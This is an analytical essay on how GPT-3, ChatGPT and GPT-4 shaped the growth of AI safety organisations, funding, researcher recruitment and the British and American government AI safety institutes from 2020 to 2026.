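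A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima gives a less flattering account, which accepts that safety concerns played a part but adds personal wounds and struggles over power and credit. Amodei gave his explanations after Anthropic and OpenAI had become rivals, when he had good reason to leave such quarrels out. GPT-3 may have made those quarrels worse by raising the value of controlling OpenAI's research, but none of these accounts shows that the group would have stayed if GPT-3 had disappointed.

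Amodei has also said that safety research helped produce GPT-3, the shock that supposedly drew others into safety work. According to The Decoder, he and his future co-founders were developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The method didn't work on models as small as GPT-1, so they built larger ones to test it.

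### The other founders

Many founders of the other new groups were already working on AI safety before GPT-3. Paul Christiano, who started the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. He was ARC's only researcher at first. When he announced it, he said he had started it to do theoretical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, which didn't require a new model.

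Redwood Research, also founded in 2021, depended more on language models. Buck Shlegeris, one of its founders, had worked at MIRI, where much of the research was mathematical. In its first large project, Redwood tried to train a language model never to continue a story with someone being injured. The project would have made little sense before models could write a passable story. GPT-3 and its predecessors gave people who already cared about safety something new to experiment on.

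Conjecture has the most direct link to GPT-3 among the groups founded in 2022. Leahy founded it with other members of EleutherAI, including Sid Black, who had worked on the attempt to copy GPT-3. EleutherAI later described itself as a launch point for its members and many new organizations.

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave, who founded the Center for AI Safety and the research non-profit FAR respectively, both did doctorates at Berkeley. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", was one of Hendrycks's advisers, and Gleave studied with Stuart Russell at the centre that opened there in 2016. FAR aimed to take on safety research that was too expensive for universities but not yet attractive to companies. Both men started their doctorates before GPT-3 and finished around 2022, so the timing of their organizations at least partly reflects how long a doctorate usually takes.

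The MATS fellowship also depended on earlier growth. Its first full-scale programme, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS. The mentors came from organizations including OpenAI, MIRI, ARC, EleutherAI and Aligned AI, the last three of which didn't exist at the start of 2020. New organizations made it possible to train more researchers, who could then start or join other organizations.

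### Money from shares and cryptocurrency

Anthropic raised far more than the non-profits. Jaan Tallinn led its first round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a second, of $580 million, in April 2022. Amodei told Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that the founders had no idea at first how the company would make money. Early investors were therefore betting on the founders' beliefs or talent rather than a business plan.

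Most of that money shouldn't count as safety funding, because Anthropic needed it to train its own models. McAleese later estimated that between 10 and 40 of the company's 164 employees worked on safety. Grants to non-profits are a better measure of safety funding, though much smaller. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave Redwood about $9.4 million in late 2021.

Much of this money came from people whose fortunes had just grown. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, whose share price rose several-fold in 2021. Cryptocurrency prices rose even more. That year an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it another $4 million. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation that McAleese values at $665 million. He leaves it out of his annual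 totals, which is reasonable because the institute has spent slowly. He estimates its 2024 grants at about $5 million.

The cryptocurrency boom could explain these gifts without GPT-3. The boom of 2017 had also brought money to MIRI, years before GPT-3 was released. During both booms, MIRI's work on the theory of intelligent agents had little to do with language models.

### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to pay for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI and pandemics. McAleese estimates that by August this one fund had given about $32 million to AI safety, more than three times what Farquhar had forecast the entire field would spend in 2017.

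Its grants varied widely in size and purpose:

- $5 million to Ought, a non-profit, for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models
- $1.5 million to the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine for research on alignment theory
- $490,000 for a programme teaching students about safety in machine learning
- $250,000 for an AI Impacts survey on when AI will outperform people

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Some recipients had to return money they had received after 11 August, so McAleese ends his count on that date. Even the $32 million may be too high, since the fund may never have paid some of the grants. ARC chose to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Anthropic kept the money its FTX investors had paid for shares, which the bankruptcy estate later sold.

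FTX's collapse is the closest thing to an experiment that separates the effect of donors' wealth on funding from the effect of their beliefs about AI. GPT-3 had not become any less impressive by 12 November, the day after the collapse, but a donor that had given $32 million in about six months was gone. How much Bankman-Fried could give depended on FTX's apparent wealth. His interest in reducing distant risks came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He had supported the movement long before GPT-3.

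GPT-3 probably had more influence on what the money paid for than on how much there was. Ought couldn't have built Elicit without language models, and Redwood would have needed a different first project. GPT-3 may also have made donors more willing to fund AI safety over work on pandemics or nuclear war, but grant totals don't separate that effect from the effect of donors' larger fortunes. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after FTX's collapse, when the resulting shortage of grants had barely begun, and this timing complicates the next comparison too.

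### What became of the organizations

Unlike the Future Fund, most of the new organizations lasted. McAleese's September 2025 tables list all eight below as active. The staff numbers are his estimates of full-time-equivalent safety staff.

| Organization | Founded | Safety staff in 2025 | Main safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 2020 | 5 | Understanding and testing language models |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 | Safety research alongside building the Claude models |
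| Redwood Research | 2021 | 10 | Controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | 4 | Theoretical research |
| MATS | 2021 | 20 | Training new researchers |
| Conjecture | 2022 | 10 | Technical research |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | 10 | Research and advocacy |
| FAR | 2022 | 15 | Technical research |

Together they employed 114 people by this count, about a tenth of the field. The figure for Anthropic is probably too low, because McAleese lists the company under interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but it also does other safety research. The figure for ARC leaves out METR, which began at ARC and had 31 staff in the same tables.

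Several of these organizations were still active in 2026. MATS scheduled a programme on alignment, security and governance for 28 September to 4 December. Redwood received a large new grant that year, and EleutherAI was still publishing on its blog in May.

EleutherAI began as an attempt to copy GPT-3 but became a more conventional safety organization once other developers had made large models easy to obtain. In early 2023 it incorporated as a non-profit research institute and shifted its focus from releasing models to interpretability, evaluation and the safety of models that anyone can download. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.6 million for interpretability research in November 2023.

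Anthropic's commercial side grew much faster than its safety staff. The company started without a plan for making money, and by the time Kahn profiled it, it was worth $183 billion. In June 2026, a podcast from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) introduced Anthropic as both an AI safety company and one of the world's leading AI companies.

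## ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the rise in public attention, recruits and grants

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. GPT-3 had impressed only a small group of people, but anyone could type a question into ChatGPT for free in a web browser. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million in January 2023.

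ChatGPT surprised specialists less than it surprised the public. The model behind it had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI was already selling access to similar models. Jan Leike, a researcher at OpenAI, later told MIT Technology Review that the model was not fundamentally more capable than the company's earlier ones. GPT-4 was a bigger surprise to people who knew the earlier models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while the model behind ChatGPT had scored in the bottom 10%.

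In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the question in autumn 2023, the date came forward to 2047, after moving by only a year between 2016 and 2022 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released 15 weeks apart, so neither the surveys nor annual grant figures can separate their effects.

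### The public warnings of spring 2023

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the labs refused. Early signatories included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading lab announced a pause.

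People could sign the letter without having changed their minds. Russell and Musk had been worried about advanced AI since before AlphaGo, and Musk set up a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023) and found a wide range of motives, including alarm at how fast companies were competing to release products. Some interviewees had never expected the labs to stop.

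Bengio's account is better evidence for the effect of a capability shock. In April 2023 he wrote that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, and that the unexpected acceleration of AI had changed his opinion.

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. A few days after the report, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. ChatGPT alone can't account for his change of mind. GPT-4 was one of his reasons, but he also mentioned a Google language model from 2022 that could explain why a joke was funny. His more theoretical reason was that many copies of a digital model can share what each of them learns, while people have to teach one another slowly.

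On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easier for company executives to sign than the March letter because it didn't call for a pause or any other specific action.

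Of the responses, public attention most clearly passes the tests of timing and stated reason, but it depended on earlier growth in the field. The Future of Life Institute had received a large cryptocurrency gift in 2021, and the Center for AI Safety was founded in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave the Center $4 million in April 2023, a month before the statement. Without these organizations, ChatGPT would still have been famous, but the experts worried by it would have found it harder to make a joint statement.

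### Applications to MATS

If the attention also brought in recruits, applications to the MATS fellowship should have risen faster after ChatGPT than before. The counts below come from the programme's cohort reports and, from summer 2024 onward, from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The first figure is inferred from summer 2022's 31 fellows and 33% acceptance rate.

| Cohort | Applicants | Compared with a year earlier |
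|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | roughly 90 | |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | about 5 times |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 2.6 times |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 2.0 times |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 1.2 times |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 1.5 times |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 1.5 times |

The series is missing the winter 2022–23 cohort, which would be the best baseline. According to *SERI MATS Program*, applications for that cohort closed on 24 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release. The series has only one earlier figure, which is an estimate, so we can't calculate a growth rate before ChatGPT to compare with the rate after it.

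The fivefold rise in 2023 looks like a response to the shock. *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort* gives a deadline of 7 May, so applicants had nearly eight weeks to think about GPT-4. But MATS was also a young programme that had grown from 7 mentors to 15 within a year, so there were more people to apply to. It had advertised more widely too. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* mentions a Twitter post, a recommendation on AI safety educator Rob Miles's video channels, and more advertising to student groups. The Twitter post and videos hadn't brought a massive influx when MATS wrote this, before applications closed. The student groups had been growing, possibly because of ChatGPT.

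Applications then dipped slightly for winter 2023–24. This probably doesn't reflect fading interest, because the next two winters also drew fewer applicants than the summers before them. MATS had also cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, was running two similar programmes at the same time.

The biggest jump in MATS applications after 2023 came in summer 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. This could be a delayed response, since someone who became worried in spring 2023 might need a year to learn enough machine learning to apply. It could also reflect easier application forms. In 2023 most mentors set rigorous questions and tasks, and MATS accepted that these would put off some promising people.

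The rise in 2026 may only reflect a change in how applicants were counted. The discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders* gives two acceptance rates for summer 2025, 4.3% of first-stage applicants and about 7% of those who finished every stage. Together they imply about 2,400 first-stage applicants, compared with the 1,454 in the table. MATS changed its process for 2026, and the 2,210 applicants seem to include everyone who entered the first stage. If so, applications may not have grown that year. The cohorts also overlap, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the 2026 applicants had applied before.

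Even with these problems, the rise in interest has clearly lasted. Applications never fell back towards their 2022 level, and they roughly tripled from summer 2023 to summer 2025, a period less affected by the change in counting.

### From applicants to researchers

Far fewer people joined the field than applied. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, report that MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants into an initial training phase and that 60 of them went on to do research. The next cohort, in the winter, had 63 fellows. Both mentors' time and money limited the size of the two cohorts. Lowering the stipend alone allowed MATS to take about 18 more people in the winter. Without that change, the programme would have shrunk during the year when AI safety was most in the news.

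Some of the people MATS accepted were not new to the field. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* asked fellows what they would most likely have done otherwise. 37% said they would have been researching AI alignment anyway, mostly without a mentor, and 21% said they would have been working on something else at a technology company. The second group is better evidence of recruitment, but it included only about 13 of the 63 fellows.

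MATS (2026) found no sign in mentors' ratings that a larger pool of applicants had led to better fellows. The ratings averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for each of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26. Mentors may have raised their standards as the pool improved, so flat ratings don't rule out better fellows. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic claimed that half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. The essay's author, who helps run MATS, disagreed and argued that fellows' technical ability had risen, but accepted that many mentors now care more about research skill than about knowledge of AI safety strategy. If the critic is even partly right, the new recruits differ from earlier ones in what they want to work on, which a headcount doesn't measure.

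Training courses run by BlueDot Impact, another non-profit, provide weaker evidence. Its *Who we are* page reports over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022 but gives no annual figures. Its 2022 alignment course attracted 450 applications, nearly as many as MATS received in 2023. Of the 342 people accepted, 105 who hadn't been working on AI safety later began to. BlueDot credited the course with only about 20 of these moves, because the other 85 people were already interested. Their interest predated ChatGPT, and some may have moved into the field in 2023 without its release changing their plans.

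### The shortage of grants in 2023

MATS's shortage of money was part of a wider shortage. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) estimates that the collapse of FTX removed several hundred million dollars a year in expected donations to long-term causes, including AI safety. Much of that money was only expected, but the FTX Future Fund's $32 million for AI safety in 2022 had been a large part of the field's actual budget.

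The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, reported in September 2023 that it would be short by about $450,000 a month for the next six months. This was a small amount for the field as a whole but a large one for the fund, which gave away $6.67 million that year, or about $556,000 a month. McAleese puts the fund's median AI safety grant at $25,000, compared with $257,000 for Open Philanthropy. The shortfall therefore affected people who wanted a few months' pay to study or try a research project, such as someone who had decided to change careers after using GPT-4.

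FTX and a change in Open Philanthropy's funding both contributed to this gap. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's money in 2022. In 2023 the two organizations decided to become more independent of each other, and Open Philanthropy switched from direct grants to matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million.

Other funders also had more applicants than they could support. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with about $5 million, received some 600 applications, and the Nonlinear Network, which passes applications to several donors at once, received about 500. In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote, relying mostly on word of mouth, that grantmakers had spent years looking for enough good projects but within a month or two had begun to run out of money. Skoglund and Jona point out that hundreds of rejections don't prove a shortage unless some of the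 rejected projects deserved funding.

ChatGPT may have made the funding shortage worse. In 2023, spending probably fell and requests for money probably rose. More people wanted to work on AI safety, and governments were suddenly discussing laws that policy groups hoped to influence. Funders also had a clearer idea of what to pay for, such as tests for dangerous abilities in new models. Skoglund and Jona mention all of these as possible reasons but have no figures to show how much each contributed.

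### Why Open Philanthropy couldn't fill the gap

Open Philanthropy planned to raise its total giving across all causes from $650 million in 2022 to $700 million in 2023, but it didn't have enough people to assess the grants. Ajeya Cotra, its only grantmaker who worked mainly on technical AI safety, wrote in September 2023 that all its AI teams were badly understaffed and couldn't evaluate every plausible proposal. The division that covered AI and other global catastrophes was trying to fill 16 positions.

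A funder that relies on expert judgement can't respond to a shock in a few weeks, however rich it is. It first has to hire grantmakers, who are likely to come from the same small pool as researchers. It also needs organizations to fund, and these take time to form. Some of Open Philanthropy's large AI grants in 2023 went to existing groups, including $6.9 million to Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, gave $882,000 to Apollo Research, a new organization that MATS alumni had founded. Apollo shows how attention can eventually turn into grants, but its founders had entered the field through a programme that predated ChatGPT.

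Skoglund and Jona count five new grantmaking bodies in 2023, four of them focused on AI or other long-term causes. But the amounts were small, and some of the money came from existing donors such as Tallinn, who funded part of Lightspeed Grants.

Larger donors were expected to follow. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, roughly estimated that it knew of an additional $20 million to $100 million for AI safety in 2024. Users of the prediction site Manifold put the chance at 45% that by the end of 2024 a new donor would begin giving at least $50 million a year to reduce existential or other long-term risks. McAleese's figures for 2024 show no new donor of that size, although they would not include private gifts.

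### Grants by funder in 2023 and 2024

McAleese's estimates, in millions of dollars, show how little the main philanthropic total changed. A dash means that he gives no separate figure.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about 30 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 0 | 9.9 |
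| Future of Life Institute | – | 5 |
| AI Safety Fund | 0 | 3 |
| Manifund | – | 1.5 |
| Other | – | 1 |
| Total | – | 111.2 |

The first three funders together gave about $80 million in 2023 and about $81 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy's increase of $17.6 million almost exactly offset the fall at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund had responded quickly in 2023. Skoglund and Jona report that it gave about $18 million across all causes in 2022 and expected to give $30 million to $42 million in 2023. In 2024 it gave $19.9 million in total, so most of the increase lasted only a year.

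Nearly all the identifiable growth came from two funds set up by AI companies. OpenAI announced a $10 million grants programme in December 2023, alongside its new Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund added another $3 million. Both funds came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, when the companies behind the funds had just become the centre of public concern about AI. The shock plausibly caused both funds, but neither lasted, and OpenAI's made only one round of grants.

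The National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024 on making machine-learning systems safe under unexpected conditions, with Open Philanthropy supplying $5 million of the $20 million. Dan Hendrycks announced the programme to other safety researchers in February 2023 and wrote that it followed a year of negotiation. The discussions must therefore have begun well before ChatGPT came out, so the programme was almost certainly not a response to it.

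Funding in 2024 was also close to its earlier trend. McAleese's chart of the main funders begins in 2014, and he puts the average annual increase at about $13 million. The funders with figures for both 2023 and 2024, together with the two company funds, gave about $13 million more in 2024. The comparison is rough, because several 2023 figures are missing and the chart doesn't cover every source in the table. Open Philanthropy's own total for 2024 is also far higher than McAleese's figure for it, so its giving may have grown faster than his table suggests.

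The table excludes what AI companies and governments spent on their own safety teams, including the £100 million that Britain announced in April 2023 for an AI taskforce. Those sums were large enough that ChatGPT could have substantially increased safety spending without much of the increase appearing in grants.

### Whether extinction risk crowded out present harms

Some critics thought the attention had gone to the wrong problem. The pause letter cited a well-known paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March 2023 the four published a reply accusing the letter's supporters of focusing on imagined future dangers and ignoring harm that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, and the growing power of a few firms. In June an editorial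 in *Nature* argued that talk of an AI doomsday distracted from risks such as biased decisions and misinformation.

This objection matters because the growth in attention to AI safety would be a smaller gain than it seemed if that attention only moved from other AI harms. Researchers can also test it. If fear of extinction crowds out other concerns, people who read about extinction should become less worried about present harms.

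Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different kinds of harm. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants in general worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction.

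The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that the public can only worry about one kind of AI risk at a time. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on bias has less time for extinction risk, whereas a survey respondent can express concern about both. Months of news coverage may also affect people differently from reading a few headlines.

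Funding for work on AI's present harms seems to have continued in 2023. In November ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, committed more than $200 million to public-interest work on AI, mostly on issues such as workers' rights, democracy and discrimination. That is almost twice McAleese's total for AI safety grants in 2024, although the foundations may spend it over several years and some of it may not be new. In September Google had pledged $20 million for research on "responsible AI", a term that could cover both present harms and AI safety. These commitments suggest that ChatGPT brought in money for both kinds of work, but we can't tell from them how much work on present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

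Competition for politicians' time is a more serious possibility. Before the British government's AI summit in November 2023, more than 100 organizations and individuals, including trade unions and civil-rights groups, complained to the prime minister that the event focused on speculative dangers and excluded people already affected by AI. The summit had room for about 100 guests, so inviting more of one group meant inviting fewer of another.

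## Government AI safety institutes from 2023 onward

In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce. By November this had become the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Both still existed at the end of 2026, but by then Britain's had far more money and influence.

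### From taskforce to institute in eight months

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, dated 24 April 2023, says ministers first announced the taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's foreign and defence policy. The Refresh came out on 13 March, the day before GPT-4, so the taskforce wasn't a response to that release. It could have been a response to ChatGPT, which had been out for more than three months.

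Ministers mentioned ChatGPT and Google's rival chatbot Bard in the April announcement, but only as examples of the technology. Their reasons were mostly economic. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, talked about growth, better-paid jobs, healthcare and security. The taskforce would build "sovereign" British capability and encourage the use of safe and reliable models, starting with pilots in public services within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the most important capability Britain could develop, but because people would then trust AI enough to adopt it. The trade publication UKAuthority described the money as a response to growing awareness of ChatGPT and Bard and to concerns about them, which is plausible, though the ministers did not give this reason themselves.

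By June safety had become a higher priority. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed leading "vital AI safety research" as the taskforce's first task. Since the April announcement, Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction risk. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to build "God-like AI". GPT-4 and the public warnings could well have turned a mainly industrial policy into a safety programme, but the evidence for this is the timing, not a reason any minister gave.

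The government could move this fast partly because it modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, with similar freedom to act and direct access to the prime minister.

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the summit he launched the AI Safety Institute, which put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind were among those that agreed to work with the institute.

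### Other governments

The Biden administration placed the American institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. No law specifically established the institute, and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily.

The European Union's AI Office has a firmer legal basis. The European Commission set it up in 2024 to help enforce the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so Europe would probably have had an AI law without ChatGPT. But lawmakers expanded the rules for general-purpose models in 2023, and without those rules the office would have much less reason to study the most advanced systems. McAleese's 2025 tables list 50 staff for the office.

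In November 2024 nine countries and the EU started the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network has no legal powers.

### What changed along with the names

The British and American institutes have both dropped the word "safety" from their names since 2023. The table compares the two bodies at the end of 2026.

| | Britain | United States |
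|---|---|---|
| First funding | £100 million for the taskforce | $10 million in fiscal year 2024 |
| Regular budget in 2026 | £60 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Additional money | £120 million, announced in October 2026 | $10 million loan, split over two years |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) |
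| Parent body | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Commerce Department |
| Model testing | Continues, with published results | Continues, but publication stopped in June 2026 |
| Own statute | No | No |

Britain announced on 14 February 2025 that it was renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, criticized excessive caution about AI at a summit in Paris. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) called the change a "reset" and linked it to the government's January plan to revive the economy with AI. The institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech, and would focus more on crime and national security.

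The institute kept working on advanced AI after the change. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, a minister promised that it would test models from any country, whether or not their developers released them openly. The minister also warned that danger might come not only from people misusing the models but also from the models themselves, a risk that had been one of the main worries behind the 2023 pause letter.

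The institute also kept most of its funding. Four months after the renaming, the government's Spending Review gave it £240 million, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. DSIT's yearly figures show a 9% cut, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2029/30, and inflation will reduce the value of that flat budget further. Still, the institute, which did not exist before 2023, will receive about $80 million a year, compared with the $111 million that McAleese counted in AI safety grants for 2024.

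Ministers then added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to fears of cyberattacks and to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The technology trade association techUK had also asked for more funding for the institute, according to its *Budget Bytes*. If the government spreads the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year in total.

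The American institute's budget also stayed the same after its first renaming. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its worst disruption came nearly a year after the renaming, in April 2026, when the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily.

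In June the White House told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while officials carried out a new executive order. The center continued to test models and brief other agencies. The halt in publication is a loss even if the tests are as good as before, because outside researchers can no longer check or use the results.

The second renaming followed an executive order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so only the wording changed. A change in who controls the center may matter more. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An official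 said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Critics quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the center more prominence and possibly more money.

### The summits after Bletchley

The summits' theme changed more than either institute's work. The Seoul summit of May 2024 still focused on safety, and companies there made commitments about managing severe risks. Paris held an "AI Action Summit" in February 2025, and India held an "AI Impact Summit" a year later. By then governments wanted to talk about investment, adoption and who would benefit from AI.

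Safety remained on the agenda at the summit in India, but with lower priority. More than 100 experts published the second International AI Safety Report before the summit. Britain announced new money for safety research there, and its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that Britain had built "strong safety foundations" and could now start to enjoy the technology's benefits. His remark implied that Britain had mostly finished its work on safety, which few researchers in the field would accept.

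Geoffrey Irving, who became the British institute's chief scientist, recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that the range of safe and useful steps open to governments seemed to shrink after he joined but had recently "expanded enormously". The politics had shifted again by November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham made AI safety a priority for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20's 2027 summit.

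Political attention faded within about 15 months of the Bletchley summit and later returned. The British institute kept working throughout, which is a good argument for governments to create permanent bodies while a shock still has their attention.

### The Alignment Project

The British institute tests models and also funds outside research. Its largest known funding programme is the Alignment Project, which supports work on getting AI systems to act as people intend. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported in February 2026 that the project had £27 million for some 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Researchers also get computing power, as well as advice from the institute's scientists.

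The project's £27 million is a large sum for the field, about a third of the AI safety grants that McAleese counted for 2024. Only part of it is British public money. The backers also include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Australian and Canadian research bodies and several philanthropic funds. Not all of the money is additional to other safety funding. Some backers might have paid for similar research anyway, and adding the full £27 million to their own totals would count their contributions twice.

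The arrangement also makes the institute depend on AI companies for part of its research money, as well as for access to their models. The advisory board, which includes Yoshua Bengio, offers some protection against companies steering the grants towards convenient topics. Mia Glaese, who leads research at OpenAI, argued that independent teams need to test different assumptions because no single organization will solve the hardest problems.

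The AI Security Institute publishes test results that outsiders can use. In 2026 it reported on its website that recent open models had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government deciding whether to restrict a dangerous closed model would need to know how soon anyone could download an equivalent.

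### Keeping researchers in government

Irving had led safety-related teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he started work at the institute in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gave the shortage of people working on coordination as a reason for the move. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco area and start a non-profit, Resolution, which has since received a grant.

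His departure is weak evidence that government can't keep good researchers. He called the institute his favourite job so far, and he will keep advising it. He also thought bureaucratic obstacles had shrunk because good results had earned the institute more freedom. But as a senior researcher he had offers of interesting work elsewhere, and the institute is in London while much of the industry is in California, which better civil service rules wouldn't have changed.

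When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that most useful technical safety research had to happen inside AI companies, close to the largest models. At the institute he decided that this was wrong and that companies pursue only a narrow range of approaches, which helped persuade him to start an independent organization.

Another early member, Nitarshan Rajkumar, left in August 2024 after two years in the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Two departures are too few to measure turnover, but short stays may be normal for this kind of work. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology official, told Congress that the American center struggled to recruit experts who could easily earn more in industry. He wanted it to attract them for "tours of duty". An institute that relies on short stays can do well as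 long as it keeps finding replacements, but finding them is harder when its future is uncertain.

### Why the British institute grew stronger

Skilled staff and early access to models help, but the American center, CAISI, has both, so they don't explain the difference between the two institutes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. CAISI also tests leading models.

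The British and American institutes differ more clearly in funding. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the British institute has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. The figures differ mainly because Transformer includes half of the $10 million loan, which brings the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million. The British institute also knows its basic budget through 2029/30, so it can offer jobs and start projects that last several years.

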